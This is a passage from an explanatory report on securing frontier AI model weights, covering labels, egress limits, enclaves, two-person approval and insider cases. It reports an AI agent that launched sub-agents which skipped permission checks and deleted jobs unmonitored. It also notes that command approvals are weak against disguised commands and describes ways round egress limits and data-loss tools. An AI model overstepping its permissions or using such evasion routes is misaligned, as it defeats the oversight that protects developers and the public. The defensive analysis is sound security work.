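| project-7 | (2, {P7}) | Yes, the labels are equal | Yes, the labels are equal |
| team-share | (1, ∅) | Yes, 2 ≥ 1 and ∅ ⊆ {P7} | No, level 1 is below level 2 |

Maya can save her results in "project-7", but she can't copy the flagship to "team-share", even if she created that bucket herself. To post an ordinary document there, she has to open a separate (1, ∅) session, which cannot read the flagship. The rules restrict sessions because even a trustworthy employee may run unsafe software. If Maya installed a plotting tool with hidden malicious code, the tool would run under her session's label and could not write to "team-share".

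Because the model allows writing up, Maya's session could overwrite a critical Project 7 checkpoint that it cannot read. Many systems therefore allow writing only at the session's own label. The model also covers only the channels that the system controls. Maya can still photograph her screen, and a program can send a slow signal to another session by varying how heavily it loads a shared processor.

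### Combining labels

In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described such labels as a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. This label is called their join:

(ℓ₁, C₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, C₂) = (max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

A program that combines data from two sources gives its output the join of their labels. If Maya merges restricted results from Project 7 with critical results from Project 9, the new file has the label (3, {P7, P9}). Only people with critical clearance who belong to both projects can read it. The labels (2, {P7}) and (3, {P9}) are not comparable because neither set of compartments includes the other, so data may not flow between them in either direction.

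With 3 levels and 12 projects, the system has 3 × 2¹² = 12,288 possible labels, far more than the 144 narrow roles, but it calculates labels as needed, so nobody has to create them in advance. The join also sets a minimum label for a fine-tuned checkpoint, whereas cloud storage leaves the label to whoever uploads the file.

### SELinux on one machine

Linux can enforce labels through SELinux, a security module that the US National Security Agency released in 2000. It gives every file and every running program a type, and the operating system's kernel refuses any access that no rule allows. The laboratory could write this rule:

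```
allow interp_t weights_t:file { open read getattr };
```

Programs of type "interp_t" can then open and read files of type "weights_t" and look up their properties. They cannot copy the flagship to the shared directory unless another rule lets them write there. SELinux makes this check in addition to the ordinary Unix permissions, so if Maya made her own copy readable to every user, the kernel would still block programs whose type has no rule allowing access. The check also applies to programs running as root if the policy confines them. However, an administrator who is allowed to load a new policy or turn off enforcement can remove the protection.

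Rules about types can together allow a leak. If "interp_t" may write to "results_t", and every program may read "results_t", the flagship can reach every program in two steps. An optional policy adds levels and compartments, which prevent such leaks from a higher label to a lower one. The default policy on common Linux systems mainly confines system services and leaves users' own programs largely unrestricted, so turning on SELinux would not be enough to protect the laboratory's weights.

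SELinux stores a file's label in the file system, separately from its contents. When Maya's program sends the flagship to another machine, it normally sends only the contents. The receiving machine labels the new file according to its own policy, for example based on the directory. Linux can attach labels to network traffic, and newer versions of the network file system NFS can carry them, but both machines must support this and define the labels the same way. An ordinary cloud bucket has only editable tags. A single machine without SELinux could also expose the flagship if it can reach the same shared storage.

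### How restricted labels spread

Suppose the laboratory solved these problems and every label followed its data. Jonas fine-tunes the flagship on critical data from Project 9, and a colleague records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

| Item | Sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | None with a higher label | (2, {P7}) |
| Fine-tuned copy | Flagship and Project 9's data | (3, {P7, P9}) |
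| Activations | Fine-tuned copy and a public text | (3, {P7, P9}) |
| Chart for a presentation | Activations | (3, {P7, P9}) |
| Answer to a customer | Fine-tuned copy and the customer's question | (3, {P7, P9}) |

Maya can read the flagship model's weights but not the chart. The customer cannot read the answer, so the lab has no product to sell. Labels rise whenever someone combines data and never fall automatically. After a few projects, almost everything would be restricted or critical, and the labels would no longer distinguish a checkpoint worth millions from a chart.

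AI agents have the same problem when they read documents with different labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. For now, a system has to assume that an answer carries the labels of everything in the model's input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this safe but possibly too conservative. It describes an alternative by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced an answer and have the model answer again from those messages alone. The new answer is about as useful and may have a lower label. This can help with confidential documents, but not with the weights themselves, because every answer depends on them.

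Labels could instead record an estimate of how much an output reveals about each source, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests. This approach seems better suited to weights, since a short answer reveals very little about a 2-terabyte checkpoint.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of an agent system and measured how much usefulness it lost to this "label creep". The number of components and the way tools were divided among them substantially affected the loss. Some structural features had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. Better design reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower labels.

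Somebody has to be trusted to declassify data. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier research that classifies declassification policies by what is released, who may release it, where and when. For example, the laboratory could allow a chart of up to 1 megabyte to move from "project-7" to "team-share" once, through a single gateway, after someone outside the project has inspected it. The system in *Agent libOS* ties each release to its exact content and recipient, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different file, but it cannot control what the recipient does with the file afterwards.

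A reviewer may not notice weights hidden in an ordinary-looking chart. The size limit still helps, because 1 megabyte is only a two-millionth of the flagship model's weights. But a thief could send many charts, so the laboratory would also have to limit the total amount of data sent.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft combines isolation with such a limit. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements name security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that doesn't mean their companies endorse the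 draft.

All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, weight enclaves contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and running the models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is forbidden. Some operations on weights also need approval from two people.

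Maya could not open the flagship in a notebook, an interactive program in which researchers run a few lines of code at a time. She would have to write a script outside the enclave, wait for someone to test and sign it, and keep the results small enough to pass the bandwidth limit. If testing took one working day, she could run about 30 successive experiments in her six weeks, as many as she might try in an afternoon with a notebook.

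The rules are looser on the rest of the isolated network, where code can run without full human review. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of their own research experiments there, in confined machines with few privileges.

Attackers can still use signed code to leak weights by combining several approved operations, much as a script could repeatedly call RAND's function for reading one weight. The draft suggests having the hardware verify the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code known to be safe together. It is still unclear whether either method would work for ordinary training and interpretability research.

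The draft also requires AI chips to decrypt the weights only inside the chip and to block the host computer from reading the chip's memory, even for an administrator with root access. Current chips do not fully meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends partly on the host's processor, and commercial security designs generally do not cover physical attacks.

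Data entering the network must wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening for poisoned training examples and other attacks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available method reliably detects such content when it comes from a sophisticated attacker.

Data leaving an enclave must pass through hardware that physically limits the transfer rate, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise the limit. This avoids most of the problems with labels. Everything in the enclave counts as highly sensitive, and the system doesn't have to decide how much each file reveals about the weights, because the limit applies to all outgoing data combined.

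Limiting the outbound data rate works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A laboratory can reduce those outputs by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining many measurements into one result. A powerful model in the enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models to carry out. The SL5 draft standard does not specify a rate, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

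### Training at several sites

Each enclave must be in one building or campus, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted disks. These rules make it hard to train one model at several sites, which developers may want to do when no single site has enough power or chips.

During training, each site computes an update with roughly one number per weight, so an uncompressed update for the example laboratory's flagship model would be about as large as the model itself. A bandwidth limit that delays a thief by weeks would delay each such update just as long.

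A courier who delivered a 2-terabyte disk once a day would carry an average of 23 megabytes per second, which is enough for some purposes. But the sites would exchange updates only once a day, whereas ordinary training exchanges them after every step, often within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They say training across several sites might be infeasible or require very different methods.

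The SL5 draft standard leaves open whether an encrypted long-distance connection could be safe enough. For links between other parts of the isolated network, it requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. Even several such devices in a row might not stop the most capable states. The Task Force has asked for security analyses of these connections and for training methods that would work with physical disks.

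### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced a milder version of this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold weights. The system could block transfers when it detected unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to tighten the controls until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It did not publish the bandwidth limit.

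To limit outbound data, Anthropic had to find out what was leaving its systems and why. This also improved its ability to detect attacks. The company said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

The limits were among more than 100 new controls, but Anthropic did not intend these controls to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group it defines by access rather than skill. The group includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, so an employee in Maya's position would qualify.

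In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again listed egress limits and said they made taking "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also described controls that block writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. These controls resemble the rule against writing data to a lower security level, but they depend on whether the storage is inside the perimeter rather than on its label.

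Anthropic's August report still listed egress limits among ten controls, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version withheld caveats about six of the controls without identifying them, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known weaknesses. Sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers remained out of scope. Anthropic said no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers.

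### How long a limit delays a thief

The time needed to remove a checkpoint depends on its size S, the factor k by which a thief can compress it, the number n of separate routes out and the speed limit r on each route:

time = S / (k × n × r)

For the 2-terabyte flagship, this gives:

| Situation | 100 megabytes per second | 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, one route | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
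| Compressed to a tenth, one route | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Compressed to a tenth, four routes | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

The figures of 5.6 hours and 23 days assume that the thief takes the whole file over a single route and can use all of that route's capacity. RAND advises developers to assume at least tenfold compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise finds that compression makes theft more practical. It recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate users need and restricting transfers between internal systems.

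The number of routes can matter even more. If the laboratory limited each of 1,000 servers to 1 megabyte per second but set no limit for the whole cluster, an intruder who controlled them all could send a thousandth of the flagship from each one and finish in 33 minutes, even without compression. A limit at the cluster's exit prevents this, provided the cluster has no other exit. It would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, which is why the SL5 draft also has strict rules for buildings.

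The delay helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it. OpenAI's August procedure allowed up to an hour between a warning and a pause, which would be too slow for an 8-minute theft but fast enough for a 14-hour one. A careful thief might avoid a warning by sending data at the same times and speeds as normal traffic, though the theft would then take longer because legitimate users would need part of the capacity.

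Monitoring can also have gaps. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company discovered the problem because of the deletion. Slowly copying a checkpoint might not cause such visible damage.

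A strict enough data-flow limit makes detection less important. At 400 kilobytes per hour, the limit in RAND's example, copying out a flagship model would take 57 years even if it were compressed tenfold, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

### The cost to research and customers

A limit of one megabyte per second allows about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes per token. If each customer received 50 tokens per second, that would support 5,000 simultaneous conversations. This might suit a small laboratory, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a much higher limit, or many sites, each with a copy of the weights.

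Compressing the model's answers could allow tighter data-flow limits, because text compresses well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that weights are generally harder to compress than text, which gives the defender an advantage. It also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very strict limit and letting it answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. The quality of that text would then depend on whether the weaker model asked the right questions.

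Maya could export a 1-megabyte chart in one second, but 50 gigabytes of saved activations would take 14 hours. She could avoid most of that delay by analysing the activations on the cluster. An interpretability researcher would find the ban on interactive coding much harder to work around.

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that current practice falls short and that, unless this changes, AI may automate much of AI research before developers reach SL5. Stolen weights would then give a rival an automated research staff, which is a reason to protect them well. But automated researchers could produce far more experiments than people can test and sign. The SL5 draft lets most code run outside the enclaves, but every experiment that directly uses protected weights would still have to wait for approval.

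There is little public evidence on how much such isolation would reduce developers' productivity. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, but had not focused on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but did not publish the results of its productivity tests.

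The example laboratory need not adopt the whole SL5 design. RAND's SL3 benchmark lets approved researchers run any code behind an egress limit, so Maya could keep her notebook. This seems better for a company of 60 people, as long as the limit covers the whole cluster and is strict enough to make even a compressed copy of the weights slow to remove. Signed code and separate enclaves would make more sense if the laboratory built a model that a major state was likely to spend years trying to steal.

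## Two-person approval for reading, moving or deleting weights

An egress limit slows down a thief who already has access to the weights, while multi-party authorization requires at least one other person to agree before anyone gets access. The laboratory could apply this rule to reading the flagship model's weights, moving them to another site or deleting them. These actions carry different risks, so a version of the rule that works for one may be ineffective or too burdensome for another.

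### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These protections include "two-party control" over access to weights. By October 2024, the company was planning to use this control to end standing high-level access, according to Anthropic (2026), a page that records changes to its safety policy.

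As Anthropic describes the system, an employee in Maya's position would get access in four steps:

1. She authenticates with a physical security key, so a thief who has only her password cannot make a request in her name.
2. She writes a justification, for example that she needs the flagship to test a method for Project 7.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time she makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

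Approving each request when it is made is safer than approving access in advance. If a manager approved Maya in January for the whole year, a hacker who took over her account in June could use that approval without anyone noticing. When each request needs its own approval, the approver can ask Maya whether she made it, preferably by phone, since the hacker may also control her messages.

Automatic expiry also helps the security team spot suspicious reads. If 20 people could read the flagship's weights at any time, a read at three in the morning might be normal, but when nobody has a current approval, any read by a person is suspicious. Anthropic likewise expected two-party control to make monitoring easier.

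Anthropic did not publish how long a permission lasts or who may act as the second person. At the example laboratory's connection speed, any period longer than 27 minutes is enough to download the whole flagship model. OpenAI's AccessManager, which also combines approval with an end date, has the same weakness. A laboratory that uses two-person approval therefore still needs an egress limit.

### Anthropic's policies in 2026

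Anthropic still listed two-person approval in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A second employee had to approve requests for weights and for "other sensitive resources", which the 2025 description had not mentioned. The public version of the report leaves out some details for safety reasons.

Other measures described in the same report make a stolen approval harder to use. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems with weights. The company's systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks. If a hacker copied the credentials that Maya received after her approval, the credentials should not work from the hacker's own computer, though they might still work from Maya's laptop if the hacker controlled it.

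Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Its summary of them refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" without singling out two-party control. The specifics may change if the measures remain at least as robust, so Anthropic could replace two-party control with something else. The policy also commits the company to follow the protections described in its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. These reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders might learn of a change only after it had happened.

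### Vetted custodians in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft is more specific about who must approve. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for sensitive operations on protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five personnel clearances. Custodians and the people who vouch for them must pass interviews. Custodians also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company.

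The draft applies the same idea to physical access. It requires at least two authorized people to be present at all times in areas with protected systems, and a constant escort for anyone without the highest clearance. This closes a gap in purely digital approval, because someone alone with a server could try to remove its disks without needing approval through software.

Maya and Jonas might be able to approve each other's requests under Anthropic's published description, but under the draft they could not unless one of them was a custodian. The drawback of the draft's rule is that a small group has to handle every request. If the laboratory had three custodians, and one was on holiday and another was ill, all work that needed approval would depend on the third.

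A state that wants the weights would know whom to bribe or threaten. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether private vetting will ever be good enough for SL5, or whether developers will need government help.

### Approval workflows and their administrators

Most companies would enforce the rule with an approval workflow, a program that receives a request, waits for a second person to approve it and then changes the storage permissions. Cloud providers sell such programs, including Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management, which can require a justification and another person's approval before it activates a role for a limited time. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager works similarly. Both products grant access through roles, so the laboratory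 would need a role narrow enough to cover only the flagship.

In 2025, AWS launched Multi-party approval, a service in which a team of approvers votes on certain sensitive operations. At launch it covered access to protected backup vaults but not ordinary reads from S3.

The workflow depends on trusting the people who administer it, because they could bypass it and the log might still record an ordinary approval. For example, whoever maintains the laboratory's approval program could add a second account of their own to the list of approvers, lower the required number of approvals from two to one, or use the program's credentials to open the storage directly.

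The laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve changes to the workflow as well. Anthropic introduced similar controls for code repositories that contain security infrastructure, with extra reviews for some changes, mandatory digital signatures and a designated team for critical parts. Someone must still be able to repair the system when it breaks, usually through an emergency account. The laboratory could keep that account's credentials in a safe that takes two people to open, and alert all the managers whenever anyone uses the account.

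The rule also has to cover every route to the weights, including cluster jobs that use a service account. In May 2025, Anthropic still listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

A split key does not depend on an honest administrator in the same way. The laboratory encrypts the flagship model's weights and divides the key among n people, at least k of whom must cooperate to recover the key. Adi Shamir published a simple method for this in 1979.

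The secret s is the value of a curve at zero. The laboratory chooses a prime number p larger than any possible secret, picks random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ below p, and computes:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

"Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Person 1 receives f(1), person 2 receives f(2), and so on. Anyone with k of these values can work out the curve and therefore s, but someone with only k − 1 learns nothing about s.

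With k = 2 the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 13 and the random number is 4:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's project lead | 7 + 4 × 1 = 11 | 11 |
| Security officer | 7 + 4 × 2 = 15, remainder 2 | 2 |
| Director | 7 + 4 × 3 = 19, remainder 6 | 6 |

To combine their shares, the project lead and the security officer subtract 11 from 2 and get −9, which equals 4 modulo 13 and is the slope of the line. They then subtract this slope from the project lead's share to recover the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. The security officer alone knows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. Exactly one slope fits each of the 13 possible secrets, so all 13 remain equally likely. A real encryption key would be a number of about 77 digits, but the arithmetic is the same.

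Even the storage administrator cannot read the encrypted checkpoint without two of the three key holders. But once two holders rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and decrypt the checkpoint at any later time. The holders should therefore combine their shares inside a tamper-resistant device that decrypts the data and never releases the key. Some cryptographic methods instead let each holder do part of the decryption, so nobody ever assembles the whole key.

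Requiring more shares to recover the key (a higher k) makes theft harder but loss easier, because the key becomes unrecoverable if any n − k + 1 of the n holders lose or destroy their shares. With five holders and k = 4, a thief needs four people, but two lost shares are enough to make the only copy of a checkpoint unrecoverable. Lowering k to 2 means the key survives unless four shares are lost, but a thief then needs only two people. Three of five seems a sensible compromise for a backup.

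Split keys don't suit everyday work, because two people would have to get up whenever a training job crashed at night and had to load its last checkpoint. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues accept either split keys or approval workflows. The laboratory could use an approval workflow for reading weights on the cluster, and split keys for long-term copies and disks in transit.

### What a second approver adds

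Suppose an attacker takes over each employee's account with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Among n people, the chances that the attacker controls at least one account, or at least two, are:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

If any of the laboratory's 60 employees can open the flagship model's weights alone, the attacker has a 45% chance of succeeding. If opening them requires a second employee's approval, and any of the 60 can give it, the attacker needs two accounts and the chance falls to 12%. For a group of five, the chance is 4.9% without the approval requirement and 0.1% with it.

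Restricting access to five people without a second approval is therefore safer than letting 60 people approve one another's requests. A laboratory that introduces two-party control but lets everyone take part has left out the more effective measure, which is limiting how many people have access.

Excluding 55 people from requesting access may not be practical. The laboratory could let all 60 make requests but allow only five to approve them, with nobody approving their own. The attacker then needs to control the account of one of the five approvers and any other account, which has a 2.1% probability.

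These figures depend on the accounts being independent, and they are not. Everyone at the laboratory uses the same login system and receives software updates from the same server. An honest approver may also grant a malicious request. The table adds each of these problems separately to the case in which the attacker needs two accounts:

| Situation | 60 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts, careful approvers | 12% | 0.1% |
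| Also a 0.5% chance that one attack takes over every account | 13% | 0.6% |
| Also a 20% chance that an honest approver grants a request from a stolen account | 19% | 1.1% |

The last row assumes that an attacker with only one stolen account makes a single attempt. In both rows, the small group loses most of the benefit of the second signature. If one faulty update can compromise all five laptops, adding a third or fourth approver barely helps. Having approvers confirm requests on a separate device that doesn't receive the same updates would help more. Careless approval needs a different remedy, because a separate device doesn't make people read what they approve.

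### Collusion, habit and lack of knowledge

None of these probabilities covers employees who collude. If Maya wants to steal the flagship's weights and can choose her approver, she needs only one willing colleague among the five. If only one is willing and the system picks the approver at random, there is an 80% chance that an honest colleague sees the request. She could withdraw it and try again until it reaches the willing one, so the system should keep the same approver for repeated requests and report withdrawals.

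NIST recommends rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. This helps against two people who always work together, but a thief can still wait until a friend is on approval duty. Approvers from another team are a better choice if they have less reason to do the requester a favour. The security team could also look for pairs who approve an unusual number of each other's requests. Anthropic wants to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and AI would search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

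Approving requests out of habit may be a more common problem than collusion. Suppose 20 researchers each request access once every working day, for a total of about 5,000 requests a year. If one malicious request arrives every ten years, the approvers see about 50,000 honest requests for each malicious one. They will probably stop reading the justifications within weeks.

Anthropic reported evidence of this from a different kind of approval. When its coding assistant wants to run a command that an employee has not already allowed, the employee usually has to approve it. This review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, which Anthropic thought was probably because almost all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also let the assistant make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Approving access to weights is rarer and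 more serious, so people may take more care, but they face the same pressure.

The laboratory should therefore ask for few approvals and make each one a real check. Maya could get a week's access to the flagship on the cluster, behind an egress limit, instead of asking every morning. The security team could occasionally send false requests and count how many the approvers reject. The measured rate would replace the invented 20% in the table, though approvers who know about the tests may be unusually careful for a while.

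Some approvers can't judge a request even if they read it. Maya writes that she needs the full weights to compare how two layers represent the same concept. A security officer may not know whether she could do this with a certified function that never gives her the file. Her project lead knows, but may be too eager for the result. The laboratory could ask the lead to confirm that Maya needs this checkpoint for her current work, and the security officer to check the device, the destination, the amount of data and the end date. The approval screen should take these facts from the laboratory's systems, since a hacker can write a convincing justification.

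AI could help with the routine checks. In a test, Anthropic's automated supervisor for its coding assistant detected 91% of 187 invented attacks. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week, most of which other models had to sort before a researcher looked at a small sample. A similar system could warn an approver that Maya's request doesn't match her project. It should not count as the second person, because an AI system may itself try to obtain the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the barriers against misaligned models. An agent that acts for Maya should not approve her requests either.

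### Rules for export and transfer

Anthropic's published description concerns access to weights in general. The example laboratory could use separate rules for what people want to do with them:

| Action | Who approves | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on the cluster | The project lead and a security officer | One checkpoint for up to a week |
| Export to another organization | A security officer and a director, both outside the project | One exact file, one recipient and one use |
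| Transfer to another of the laboratory's sites | One infrastructure engineer at each site | One checkpoint, one route and a fixed number of copies |
| Permanent deletion | The checkpoint's owner and someone outside the owner's team | One exact file, after a recovery period |

Export deserves the strictest rule because the laboratory can't take the weights back. The approvers should see the recipient's name, the reason and a hash of the file. If Maya requested an export of the small model "pruned" and then replaced the file with the flagship, the hash would no longer match and the export program would block the transfer. An infrastructure engineer should run the export, so that Maya never handles the unencrypted file. Waiting one working day between approval and sending would give everyone informed of the export time to object, and few legitimate exports are too urgent to wait that long.

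The laboratory moves weights between its own sites more often, and they stay under its control. A company that serves customers from 30 data centres might copy every new model 30 times. Asking two people to approve each copy would get them into the habit of approving without checking, which makes approval worthless. Instead, they could approve the model and the list of destinations once, and a program would then make the copies. Each site would confirm the hash and register its new copy.

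When weights are transferred by encrypted disk, as in the SL5 draft, the courier should not hold any share of the key. Two people at the destination could hold the shares needed to open the disk. A thief who robbed the courier would then get only encrypted data. The courier could still lose the disk, so the sending site should keep its copy until the destination has checked the file.

A transfer approved by two honest engineers could still give a thief an easier target if the destination site had no egress limit. The laboratory should treat any transfer to a site with weaker controls as an export.

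### Deletion, recovery periods and locked copies

Two-person approval alone protects poorly against mistaken deletion because both people can easily approve deleting the wrong file, especially if it has an ambiguous name like "final-v2-old". They may not notice the mistake until someone needs the file.

A recovery period gives people time to notice a mistaken or malicious deletion. When someone asks to delete a checkpoint, the storage system hides it but keeps its contents for a set period, such as 30 days, during which either the requester or the owner can restore it. Permanent deletion requires two approvals at the end of this period. The system should prevent any one person from shortening the period, because a malicious administrator could otherwise set it to zero and delete everything.

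Training runs produce too many checkpoints to treat them all this way. A run that saves 2 terabytes every four hours produces 12 terabytes a day, so a 30-day recovery period would require 360 terabytes of storage for deleted files alone. Two people could instead approve a general rule for such runs, such as having a program keep one checkpoint per day and delete the rest after a week. The 30-day period would then apply only to checkpoints someone had marked as important.

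The laboratory should also keep a locked copy of its most valuable checkpoints. In the strict mode of S3's Object Lock, nobody can delete a file before its retention date, not even the account's root user. Anyone who can close the AWS account could still destroy the copy, so it should be in a separate account with different administrators, and closing that account should require several people. Azure Backup has a related feature that requires a backup administrator to get permission from the owner of a separate resource before switching off protections against deletion.

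In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models that see significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A company that makes such a commitment should not let any two employees delete the last copy of a released model, even for good reasons. Its policy could forbid permanent deletion of these weights, and changing the policy would require a decision by the company's leadership.

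Preserved weights remain worth stealing, at least until freely available models overtake them. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key into shares held by different people reduces the risk, but the company then has to preserve the key for as long as the weights. Holders leave, die or forget where they stored their shares. The company could ask them once a year to prove that their shares still work, and create a new set whenever a holder leaves. The old shares can still be combined after that, so the company must also destroy enough of them that former holders can't recover the key from the ones they kept.

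Two-person rules can be dangerous in an emergency. NIST warns organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when immediate responses are necessary to protect public safety or the environment. If an intruder is copying the flagship model's weights, any security officer should be able to cut the connection alone, though restoring it can require a second person's approval. A false alarm would then interrupt the laboratory's work for some hours, which is less harmful than a delay that could let the intruder take the weights.

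### Insiders outside Anthropic's standard

ASL-3 is not meant to stop people who can request the weights through two-party control, because Anthropic classes them as "sophisticated insiders". The standard covers only "basic insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people without lasting or temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic says the control mainly protects against someone who compromises a single account.

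The exclusion was new when Anthropic activated the standard. Before May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. It called the revision minor.

The definition led to a public dispute about the data centres where Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for customers. In November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but the critic said a team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies could get physical access to a machine and extract the weights. Two-party control would not stop the team because nobody would submit a request. The critic considered such a theft unlikely but thought Anthropic's promise covered it.

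Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee first argued that the scenario had been out of scope since the change in May. The critic objected that "insider" would then include perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, many at other companies, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

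The employee then said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights and did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems. On his reading, the standard covers data-centre staff who can reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he had not seen all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

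Participants also disagreed about whether such a theft would work. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside review had found no gaps in this design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating hardware protections. The SL5 draft's warning about physical attacks on AI chips gives this objection some support.

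Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including safeguards against insiders and approval controls for deploying models. Outsiders can't check how well these work. The critic seems right about the wording, because "access to systems that process model weights" covers many data-centre employees who have no permission to read the weights. That doesn't show that any of those employees could steal the weights. A laboratory that rents its machines could avoid the ambiguity by listing separately which of its own employees and which of its suppliers' staff it expects its controls to stop.

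Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further than ASL-3. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would have to apply to the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Developers would find it hard to meet them with two-person approval alone, because a chief executive can usually choose the second person.

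## Insiders with legitimate access at Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's standard leaves out people who already have access to the weights or can request it. Two criminal cases concern employees with legitimate access to valuable information, though neither is about stolen weights. In one, a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. In the other, prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, but no court has convicted him.

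### What Linwei Ding's job let him read

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, including programs that help GPUs, the most common AI chips, run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

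Google restricted the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them, as a well-designed role would. It also identified every device on its network, logged file transfers and used a data loss prevention system, which monitors data leaving the company. Ding passed the access checks because he was authorized to see the files.

He took more than 1,000 files between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, or about three a day. He pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* alleges that this evaded the data loss prevention system, perhaps because the new PDFs no longer resembled the originals.

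About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding later founded his own company in Shanghai, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

### How Google found out

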